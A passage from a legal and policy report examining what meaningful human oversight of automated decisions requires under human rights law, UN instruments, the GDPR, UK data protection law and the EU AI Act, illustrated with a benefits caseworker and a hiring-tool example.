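Amoroso then looked for the duty outside the treaty. Under human rights law, states must not violate rights and also have "positive obligations" to protect people from harm. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must adopt effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights, typically in cases about dangerous industries and environmental hazards.

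Amoroso extended that reasoning to AI, arguing that AI systems make unpredictable errors, some of which even their developers cannot explain. When a system informs decisions about people's rights, such errors are a foreseeable risk that states must contain. Humans also err, but in different ways, because they understand what a case is about and what the decision will lead to. A person can therefore catch mistakes that the system cannot recognise. Technical safeguards, such as an AI system that checks itself, cannot at present replace that judgement. Amoroso concluded that states are obliged to require human oversight if nothing else can contain the risk.

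This argument does not depend on the AI treaty entering into force, because the European Convention on Human Rights already binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe. The Convention does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan, so for them the argument would need support from other human rights treaties. Amoroso mentions that other human rights bodies take similar views but bases the argument mainly on European case law.

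The best objection to Amoroso is in the explanatory report, where the Council of Europe wrote that states owe "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means" under human rights law. They may therefore choose how to protect people, as long as they do protect them. On Article 15, the drafters added that states must keep *existing* guarantees available and effective when AI is involved. A government could reply to Amoroso that it protects benefit claimants by testing the software, auditing refusals for bias, and paying claimants provisionally while they appeal. The drafting history also supports the government, because the negotiators removed a right to human review from the draft, and Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows preparatory work to be used as an aid in interpreting a treaty.

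Amoroso would have to answer that a free choice of means matters little when only one of them works. The legal duty then depends on two factual claims, one of which is that human overseers prevent or mitigate AI failures "in most cases". Amoroso asserts this without measuring it. Poland's employment advisers had the power to correct an algorithm but neither the time nor the training to do so, which shows how far practice can fall short. Amoroso accepts that time pressure, deference to superiors and fear of punishment can turn oversight into rubber-stamping, and so asks for training, usable interfaces and a workplace where staff feel safe to intervene.

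The other claim, that no technical safeguard can replace human judgement, may not stay true. Amoroso derives the duty from the need to reduce risk, so it would lose much of that basis if a second AI model caught more of the benefits software's errors than caseworkers do. An argument from dignity would be stronger, since a claimant might be entitled to have a person consider her case however few mistakes a machine makes. The treaty offers some support for this argument, as Article 7 protects human dignity and autonomy, and the Council of Europe explained that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points".

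A state could probably comply with the treaty without requiring a caseworker to check each refusal, provided that its other remedies worked. Amoroso's argument from human rights law is most persuasive where harm comes fast and no later remedy can undo it. The argument may also become more influential over time. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, another legal analysis of the treaty, argues that its principles, including transparency and oversight, can guide how human rights standards develop.

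### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the text, which covers only non-military AI. The Assembly encourages governments to promote human oversight of systems that make or support decisions affecting users. Its examples are review of automated decisions, a human alternative where appropriate, or effective redress for people harmed by a decision. Because the examples are alternatives, a benefits office that only compensated claimants after wrongful refusals could claim to have followed the resolution.

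Negotiators finished the Council of Europe's treaty that same month, and the United States had reportedly resisted binding language on human involvement in it. The two positions are compatible, because a government can think human oversight is a good idea without wanting a treaty to require it.

The Assembly also called on states to refrain from using, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Each government decides which systems meet that description.

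In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. They promised a human-centric approach to these technologies, with effective human oversight at every stage from pre-design to decommissioning, and agreed to promote "robust" human oversight of AI. The Compact does not define "effective" or "robust". It covers more of a system's life than the March resolution but gives fewer indications of what an overseer would do.

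The Compact also led to two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and included human oversight among the Dialogue's topics, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose duties on states. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the European Union's statement at the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), this was the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting dedicated to AI governance.

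The European Union told the meeting that frontier AI was reaching capabilities unimaginable only months or even weeks earlier. It called for timely information sharing and cross-border preparedness, and described its own approach as "human-centric". It proposed to judge the Dialogue by the clarity it brought and by participants' willingness to keep working together. The EU did not mention human oversight, even though EU law requires it for high-risk systems. The statement was general, so the omission hardly means that the EU has changed its position.

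Set against the five comparison questions, the instruments look like this:

| | OECD | UNESCO | Council of Europe treaty | UN resolution and Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What** | Systems, throughout their life cycle | Decisions, systems and their use in society | Activities in a system's life cycle, with exemptions for defence and most research | Automated decisions; systems throughout their life cycle |
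| **Who** | AI actors, including developers and deployers | Individuals and the public | States and independent supervisory bodies; human overseers only in the commentary | Mainly governments; overseers not specified |
| **When** | As the context requires | At any stage; before irreversible decisions | Throughout the life cycle; remedies after a decision | At every stage; review of decisions |
| **Power** | Override, repair, decommission | Final human determination in grave cases; staff can correct decisions | Complaints and remedies; states consider bans | Review, human alternatives or redress; states stop unlawful uses |
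| **Information** | Data, factors and logic, where feasible and useful | Reasons for decisions that affect rights | Enough to contest a decision | Notice and explanation |

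## When does human involvement in a decision count as meaningful?

Human involvement counts as meaningful when a person considers the individual case and has a real chance to change the outcome before it takes effect. Data protection authorities have defined this in much more detail than the UN's members did in the Global Digital Compact. The most complete international text is the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025).

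European data protection law sets stricter rules for decisions a machine makes alone than for decisions in which a person plays a real part. Authorities therefore have a legal reason to care whether a benefits caseworker, for example, is deciding claims or just clicking "accept".

### Article 22 and the token human

The stricter rules are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone unemployment benefit clearly has such an effect.

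An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Human involvement before a decision can therefore keep the case outside Article 22, while involvement afterwards is a safeguard for people who have already been subject to an automated decision.

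The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The office could therefore be in breach even if the woman with the gap in her employment record had not objected.

Much then depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. Regulators early on rejected a literal reading, which would let any organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click once to approve a decision. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the British and EU authorities had already advised that reviewers must actually check a system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it. If they only rubber-stamp it, the system is still effectively making the decision.

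The Dutch data protection authority applied the rule in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824.99 million. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions "first", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

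Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews. Those reviews address the Dutch regulator's objection only if they took place before drivers lost access to their income.

### When a score largely settles the outcome

The CJEU's leading judgment on Article 22 concerns a credit score. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the result to lenders. One lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added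 that the lenders made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and it significantly affected the woman who brought the case, because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a "determining role".

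The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no special information about the score, and the lender generally would not have that information to give her.

The CJEU found that the decision was made before any bank employee had seen the loan application, and it did not examine how carefully employees read applications. A human signature at the end of a process therefore does not always take the process outside Article 22.

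It is less clear how far the judgment reaches. The judges set no percentage at which a score becomes "determining", and their reasoning relied on there being three parties. If a separate agency scored claimants and the benefits office almost always followed the score, the judgment would fit well. An office that ran the software itself could argue that there was no such gap in legal protection to close. It would then have to show that its own caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

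Article 22 may also change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed its position on simplifying the EU's data protection rules, as set out in its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### The Global Privacy Assembly's six considerations

An organisation can learn from the word "solely" what to avoid, but little about how to design a caseworker's job. The Global Privacy Assembly addressed this problem in a resolution at its meeting in Seoul, held from 15 to 19 September 2025 according to the EDPS's *Global Privacy Assembly 2025* (2025). Canada's privacy commissioner proposed the resolution with thirteen co-sponsors, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution is not legally binding, but many of the authorities that supported it enforce binding laws.

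The Global Privacy Assembly treats human oversight as running through the whole decision-making process. Human review, in which the person affected can put their case, is only one activity within it. An office that let software send out refusals unchecked but offered claimants a good appeal would have little oversight beyond that review.

The resolution then names six considerations that may affect whether oversight is meaningful:

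- **Agency.** The overseer has effective control, can act independently and does not fear repercussions. A whistle-blowing procedure may help.
- **Clarity of role.** The overseer knows which job she has: assessing a decision the system has made, accepting, rejecting or modifying its recommendation, or treating its output as one input among many.
- **Knowledge and expertise.** She can judge whether an output is accurate and appropriate and what it could do to the person affected. She also knows the system's limits and her own susceptibility to automation bias.
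- **Resources.** She has enough time, a reasonable workload, usable information about the case and the system, and colleagues or experts to consult. Where appropriate, she can put questions to the person affected.
- **Timing and effectiveness.** She acts while it is still possible to contest the output or limit its effects. Oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after they have felt the consequences.
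- **Evaluation and accountability.** Her employer judges her on how diligently she did the task, whatever the outcome of the decision. The organisation remains accountable for that outcome.

The list sets no threshold for meaningful involvement. The authorities wrote that "some or all" of the considerations may matter, and that the oversight needed depends on the context and the possible impact. Still, failing on one consideration can make the others ineffective. For example, an expert with full authority but no time to read the file cannot use her expertise or her authority.

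The employer has to provide nearly all of these. Australia's Robodebt case suggests this emphasis is sensible. Between 2016 and 2019, the government's Robodebt system matched tax records with welfare claims and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could override them, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets. Better-trained staff under the same targets would probably have done much the same.

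### Testing the overseer

The Global Privacy Assembly also suggests that employers train overseers before they start, repeat the training regularly, and involve overseers in designing the process. It says employers should include human oversight in their impact assessments before using a system, and can set a level of risk above which the system must stop and wait for a person.

Two of the suggestions produce evidence about whether oversight works. The first is that overseers should record their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output, so that the organisation can see where the system keeps going wrong. The records can also expose overseers who introduce their own biases. But if a caseworker has to write a paragraph to override the software and can accept its recommendation with one click, the extra work gives them a reason to accept. Asking for a short reason in both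 cases would remove most of the difference in effort.

The second is what the authorities call "secret shopping", in which an organisation deliberately sends its overseers wrong decisions to see whether they notice. The EDPS describes software already used in airport security that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. This measures screeners' performance and keeps them alert to threats they rarely see. A benefits office could do the same with invented claimants, so that no real person would be wrongly refused if a caseworker missed the error.

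A low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were right to agree. An organisation could find out by planting errors, because it would know in advance which outputs an attentive officer should reject.

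### What oversight cannot do

The first of the authorities' two concessions is that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a system that is badly designed, misapplied or fundamentally flawed. An organisation must first decide whether AI is suitable for the task and whether its chosen system works. For example, the EDPS reports that the providers of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, relied on oncologists to catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

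Meaningful oversight may sometimes be impossible because a system makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to monitor each one. The Global Privacy Assembly advises organisations in that position to consider alternatives, such as analysing samples of decisions.

Sampling is much better at finding patterns than at protecting individuals. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a week and checks 200 at random. Each claimant has a 2% chance that someone checks her file, and the check may come after the decision letter has gone out. The office may also miss patterns. If 3% of claimants have irregular work histories, the sample will contain about six of them, too few to show reliably that the software refuses them twice as often as other people. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that cover different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

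If people review only a sample of an office's decisions, most of its decisions are in effect still solely automated, though sampling may be good management. In the EU, the office would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for the decisions nobody reviewed.

### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended the country's version of the GDPR, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act's data protection provisions are all in force, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

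The Act left "meaningful" for the regulator to spell out, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives five criteria. The person should:

1. review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter it;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
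5. take into account the relevant data and factors.

A person must do this for every decision before the organisation applies it. The ICO rules out occasional spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. It also does not count designing the system as meaningful involvement, because that happens long before the individual case arises. It does count the involvement of an HR manager who reviews the records of an automatic clocking-in system before deciding whether to warn an employee for lateness.

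The test predates the statute. In earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO already asked whether someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it. Employers have still found the test hard to follow. When the regulator looked into automated recruitment, most employers said that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers saw the scores and chose the candidates. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence suggested otherwise. In one of its case studies, a manager studies the candidates whom the software marks green, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Her rejections of the reds count as solely automated decisions, even though she clicks to reject each candidate.

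The same employee using the same tool can be meaningfully involved in one person's case and not in the next. The people the software scores low get the least attention, and they have the most to lose from a mistake.

On authority, training and timing, the British criteria overlap heavily with the Global Privacy Assembly's six considerations. The British criteria do not mention workload or how employers evaluate overseers, although the ICO describes its list as non-exhaustive and its recruitment findings discuss the pressure of high volumes. The fifth criterion is a useful addition because it concerns what the person does with the case, whereas an office could satisfy all six of the Assembly's considerations on paper even if its caseworker never opened a file.

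The two legal systems differ most in what happens when a decision fails the test. Under the GDPR, a significant decision without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with restrictions that mainly protect sensitive information such as health data. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, offer human intervention and let them contest the result. The ICO tells employers that they can either involve a person properly in every decision or automate it and apply the safeguards. A British benefits office that could not afford to involve a person in every decision might lawfully automate them instead. A claimant would then get human intervention only after a refusal, and only if she asked for it.

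The guidance is still a draft. The ICO published it in March 2026 and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's November report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

Regulators also differ on whether human involvement must improve decisions to count as meaningful. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. Under the British criteria, a trained caseworker who weighed every file honestly but missed most of the software's errors would probably still count as meaningfully involved. Those criteria are reasonable for judging who made the decision but weak for judging whether the claimant is any safer, since experiments show that even conscientious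 experts overlook a machine's mistakes.

### Four minutes a file

Suppose the benefits office gives one caseworker 120 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day. She has four minutes for each file if she works without interruption, or three and a half if she spends an hour on lunch and messages.

The caseworker knows benefits law well, but nobody has told her how the software reads employment records. She sees a one-line reason for each recommendation and can open the file behind it. She can accept a recommendation with a click, but has to write an explanation if she overrides it. Her manager counts the claims she closes, and the letters go out overnight.

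Neither the Global Privacy Assembly nor the ICO sets a minimum review time, and some checks are quick. Suppose a caseworker has 120 claims to check in a day. A file in which all the documents agree takes her three minutes, and one with a gap in the employment record takes twenty, because she has to look for payslips or call the claimant. Even if she works all 480 minutes of her day, she can handle at most seven difficult files (113 × 3 + 7 × 20 = 479). If one claim in ten has a gap, she needs 564 minutes, or nearly nine and a half hours. She will have to skim, and she can save the most time by skimming the difficult files.

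Against the six considerations, the arrangement does badly:

| Consideration | As things stand | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | Doubtful: she may override, but each override takes extra time and lowers her count | Drop the daily target, ask for a short reason either way, and give her a safe way to report pressure |
| **Clarity of role** | Fails: nobody has said whether she decides claims or checks the software | Put in writing that she may accept, reject or change any recommendation |
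| **Knowledge and expertise** | Half met: she knows the law but not the software's weak points | Train her on real errors, including misread employment gaps, and repeat the training |
| **Resources** | Fails for all but the simplest files | Give her fewer files, the underlying records, a colleague to consult and time to call claimants |
| **Timing and effectiveness** | Passes: she acts before the letters go out | Hold back any file she has not reached |
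| **Evaluation and accountability** | Fails: her manager rewards speed | Judge her on how carefully she checks |

Most of these changes are cheap, but giving her enough time to check each file is expensive. If one file in ten is difficult, a proper check takes 4.7 minutes on average, so she could manage 89 files instead of 120 in a realistic working day of 420 minutes. If one file in four is difficult, the average rises to 7.25 minutes and she could manage 57. The office would then need more than twice as many caseworkers for the same number of claims.

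A manager might try to save money by letting the software grant claims on its own and sending only the proposed refusals to the caseworker. If there were 30 proposed refusals a day, she would have 14 minutes for each. But every grant would then be a solely automated decision with legal effects, and in the EU the office would probably need a law authorising it. If the software granted a claimant too little money, no person would have checked the decision.

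Or the software could sort the files into easy and difficult ones. But if it has misread the gap in the woman's record, it may classify her file as easy, so the caseworker would have to check a random selection of easy files too. For some of these, she could record her own decision before seeing the recommendation, which the EDPS suggests as a way to detect automation bias when a task is not urgent.

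The office could then test whether the changes had worked by giving each caseworker one planted faulty file a day. A caseworker who caught 15 of the 20 files planted in a month would have a detection rate of 75%, but with so few tests her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Ten caseworkers would together check 200 planted files, enough for a fairly reliable team rate. If a trained team with enough time still missed a quarter of the planted errors, the office would have to correct how the software reads employment records or stop using it for refusals.

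## What must companies and users do under the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, to assign suitable people to oversee it. Neither article applies until December 2027 at the earliest, but companies developing products for sale after that date have to plan for them now.

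Suppose a software company, the provider, is developing a hiring tool that reads CVs, gives each applicant a score out of 100 and drafts rejection emails for the low scorers. A logistics firm, the deployer, plans to use it to fill 30 supervisor jobs and expects 1,200 applications. The developers haven't noticed that the tool doesn't recognise vocational certificates from several other EU countries, so it scores the people who hold them too low.

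### Why a recruiter's involvement does not exempt the tool

Employment is one of eight areas in which the Act treats listed uses of AI as high-risk. Like the benefits software, the hiring tool would still be high-risk even if a person made every final decision. This is because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May. The high-risk rules still require human involvement.

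The stricter rules in Article 22 of the GDPR do not apply when a person has a genuine say in the decision, whereas the AI Act makes human oversight one of the employer's obligations.

The exception for narrow or preparatory tasks would not apply to the firm either, because it excludes systems that profile people, and scoring applicants from their personal data is profiling.

The guidelines are not legally binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The newsletter also predicted that national authorities would follow the guidelines' general direction when enforcing the Act. The guidelines help a company work out whether it is covered, but are much less help with what good oversight looks like, which the Commission has left to further guidelines and technical standards.

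### Designing the tool

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim of this oversight, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. For example, a recruiter might foreseeably misuse a hiring tool by sending out the rejections it drafts without reading them.

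Under paragraph 2, oversight should address in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The software company should therefore test its tool on foreign certificates before selling it, and it cannot rely on recruiters to spot the errors instead.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must work out oversight measures before the product goes on the market. It can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the tool could hold each rejection email until a recruiter has opened the applicant's CV, and the deployer could have a second recruiter read a random sample of low-scoring applications every week.

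*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for hiring tools. Because a provider could be tempted to leave the difficult parts to its customers, the checklist includes questions about whether the deployer's measures are feasible and whether the provider has explained how to carry them out. It also covers whether the two companies have a way to revise the measures as new risks appear.

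Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The overseer must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and to detect and deal with anomalies. The software company could tell recruiters which countries' certificates it tested, and show them what share of applicants from each country the tool shortlists.
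- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The tool could hide its score until the recruiter has noted her own first impression. A warning on the screen would be cheaper, and since the Act only requires that people can "remain aware" of the tendency, a provider could argue that a warning is enough.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 62 might mean that the applicant did better than 62% of the others, or that she meets 62% of the criteria. The recruiter has to be able to tell which.
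- **Disregard or override it.** In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If a rejection email has already gone out, the recruiter needs a way to put the applicant back in the running.
- **Stop the system.** The overseer must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For the hiring tool, this would mean that no more emails go out and no applications disappear.

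### Selling it

The provider supplies the tool with instructions for use, which have more legal weight than a user manual normally does. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with these instructions. If they require a recruiter to read every application that scores below 40 before rejecting it, the logistics firm must arrange for that. If they only recommend "appropriate human supervision", the firm learns very little about what to do.

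The software company has a commercial reason to write demanding instructions, which make it easier to blame the customer when something goes wrong, but also to write light ones, which make the tool look cheaper to run. A careful buyer would ask how many minutes of a recruiter's time each application needs and who tested that figure.

### Using it

The logistics firm must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, describes this as the only explicit oversight obligation on deployers and finds the Act more prescriptive about providers. The Act does not define "support". Time is the most obvious kind, and a regulator could reasonably read the word to include a manageable workload. But an employer could respond by citing Article 26, which also preserves the deployer's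 freedom to organise its own resources.

Many deployers do not realise that these duties are theirs. A consultant who prepares organisations for the Act, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports repeatedly hearing that oversight is "the vendor's job".

Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. Suppose 150 of the firm's 1,200 applicants hold certificates from the affected countries, and the tool shortlists three of them (2%) but 97 of the other 1,050 (about 9%). Someone at the firm has to compare the totals for the two groups to notice the gap.

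If the firm has reason to think that the tool may threaten applicants' fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules on products), without undue delay. These duties apply once the firm has "reason to consider" that the tool may present a risk, so it must act without waiting for proof, even though the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as less experience among those applicants. After a serious incident, the firm must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

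Where the firm controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also keep logs, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and inform staff and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

Some deployers have different duties. A public body such as the benefits office must check that the system is in an EU database and must not use it if it isn't. A bank meets its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

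### Two people for a biometric match

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a football stadium's cameras identify a visitor as a banned fan, two stewards must each confirm the match before anyone turns him away.

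The word "separately" is important. Suppose each steward would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm about one in a hundred. If the second steward sees the first one's verdict and always goes along with it, the rate stays at one in ten and the second check adds nothing.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could argue that a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. But the exception removes the second check where an error could do the most harm, since a wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

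Article 26 partly makes up for this in police work. When police use an AI system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, they need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They do not need it for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Article 26 contains no equivalent rule for migration or asylum authorities.

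### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed Articles 14 and 26 along with the other high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers split the AI amendments from a larger package and fast-tracked them so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July.

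The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| From | What applies | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and prohibited practices | The firm may not use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply | No oversight duties yet |
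| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August | No oversight duties yet |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | No change; this date matters for products such as medical devices |

The new prohibitions apply to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

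In early December 2026, the logistics firm could therefore use the tool without breaching Article 14 or Article 26. It would still have to comply with employment law, anti-discrimination law and the GDPR. Applicants affected by listed uses such as hiring get the Act's protection sixteen months later than originally planned.

Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that releases its hiring tool in November 2027 and barely changes it could stay outside the oversight rules for years. But vendors often update such software, so how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on what authorities consider a significant change.

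Cornelia Kutterer of the Université Grenoble Alpes suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that employers who want to prepare could start from data protection law. This is a sensible first step, because its criteria for meaningful human involvement cover authority, training and timing. But the criteria focus on individual decisions and would not by themselves lead an employer to compare shortlisting rates across groups.

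### Turning Article 14 into something testable

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene or how many errors an overseer may miss. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. European standards bodies draft these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

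The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared only in October 2026. The others were still under development.

Human oversight was originally part of a draft that also covered logging and transparency. It now has a draft of its own, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published in August 2026 and opened to public comment until 7 October. The contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show how much more specific it is than the law. It has clauses on:

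- how much time people have to react to a problem, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible;
- three categories of oversight: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously;
- limits on the risk that may remain when a provider relies on measures carried out by the deployer;
- testing for automation bias, in addition to making people aware of it;
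- separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state;
- the independence and competence of the people who check biometric matches.

The clause on testing for automation bias may be the most demanding. A software company that relied on an on-screen warning might have to test whether the warning changes how recruiters behave. The clause on residual risk could also give the company less freedom to leave serious problems to its customers. Both clauses could still change before the standard becomes final.

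The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are preparing a document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, describes it as guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems for organisations of every type. The document will help a company set up an oversight process, but a company could not use it to prove that its tool meets Article 14, because it contains guidance rather than requirements. An ISO/IEC document also does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. In the meantime, providers can use national advice, such as the practical guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA.

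Relying on standards in this way makes rule-making less open. Legislators agreed on the word "effectively", and technical committees are now deciding much of what it will mean in practice. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how these standards are made. DIN sells copies of the draft standard on human oversight for €105.20 or more.

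### Must oversight work, or only be possible?

Lawyers and researchers already disagree about what Article 14 requires, and no court can settle this until the article applies. Under its text, people must be *able* to oversee a system effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) takes this to mean that Article 14 "requires that a human be able to override", not that a human be present. On a narrow version of that reading, the software company has met the requirement once a competent recruiter can reject a score, even if no recruiter ever does.

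*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) puts more weight on the word "effectively" and places the overseer on the loop. A recruiter who clicks to approve every rejection is in the loop but may provide no oversight. Someone on the loop, who monitors the results from outside the decision chain and can halt the tool, might protect applicants better.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since neither treats a person's mere presence as enough. The hard case is a recruiter who has an override button but would almost never use it, because the interface steers her towards accepting the tool's output. The stricter reading fits the text better here, because the word "effectively" would add little if a working button were enough, and lawmakers would have had no reason to mention automation bias. Still, paragraph 2 only says that oversight "shall aim" to prevent or minimise risks, so one missed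 error does not prove a breach. A reasonable test would be whether typical recruiters, using the tool under normal conditions, have a realistic chance of catching the errors that matter.

Authorities could check this with methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). With a checklist, an inspector would confirm that the hiring tool has an override function and that recruiters attended a course. This takes little effort, but a firm whose recruiters never override anything could pass. In an experiment, the inspector would plant errors in the rankings and count how many the recruiters corrected, although the Act sets no pass mark. This measures oversight itself, but the results depend on who takes part, and the provider's volunteers may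 be more attentive than the logistics firm's staff in a busy week.

Effective oversight would be harder still if the hiring tool became an agent that searched for candidates, wrote to them and booked interviews. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the abilities in Article 14(4) presuppose a degree of control over agents that is hard to establish in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that, because oversight must be effective, if people cannot oversee an agent well enough by reacting to what it does, its provider must also design it so that they can address problems in advance.

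### How much oversight is proportionate?

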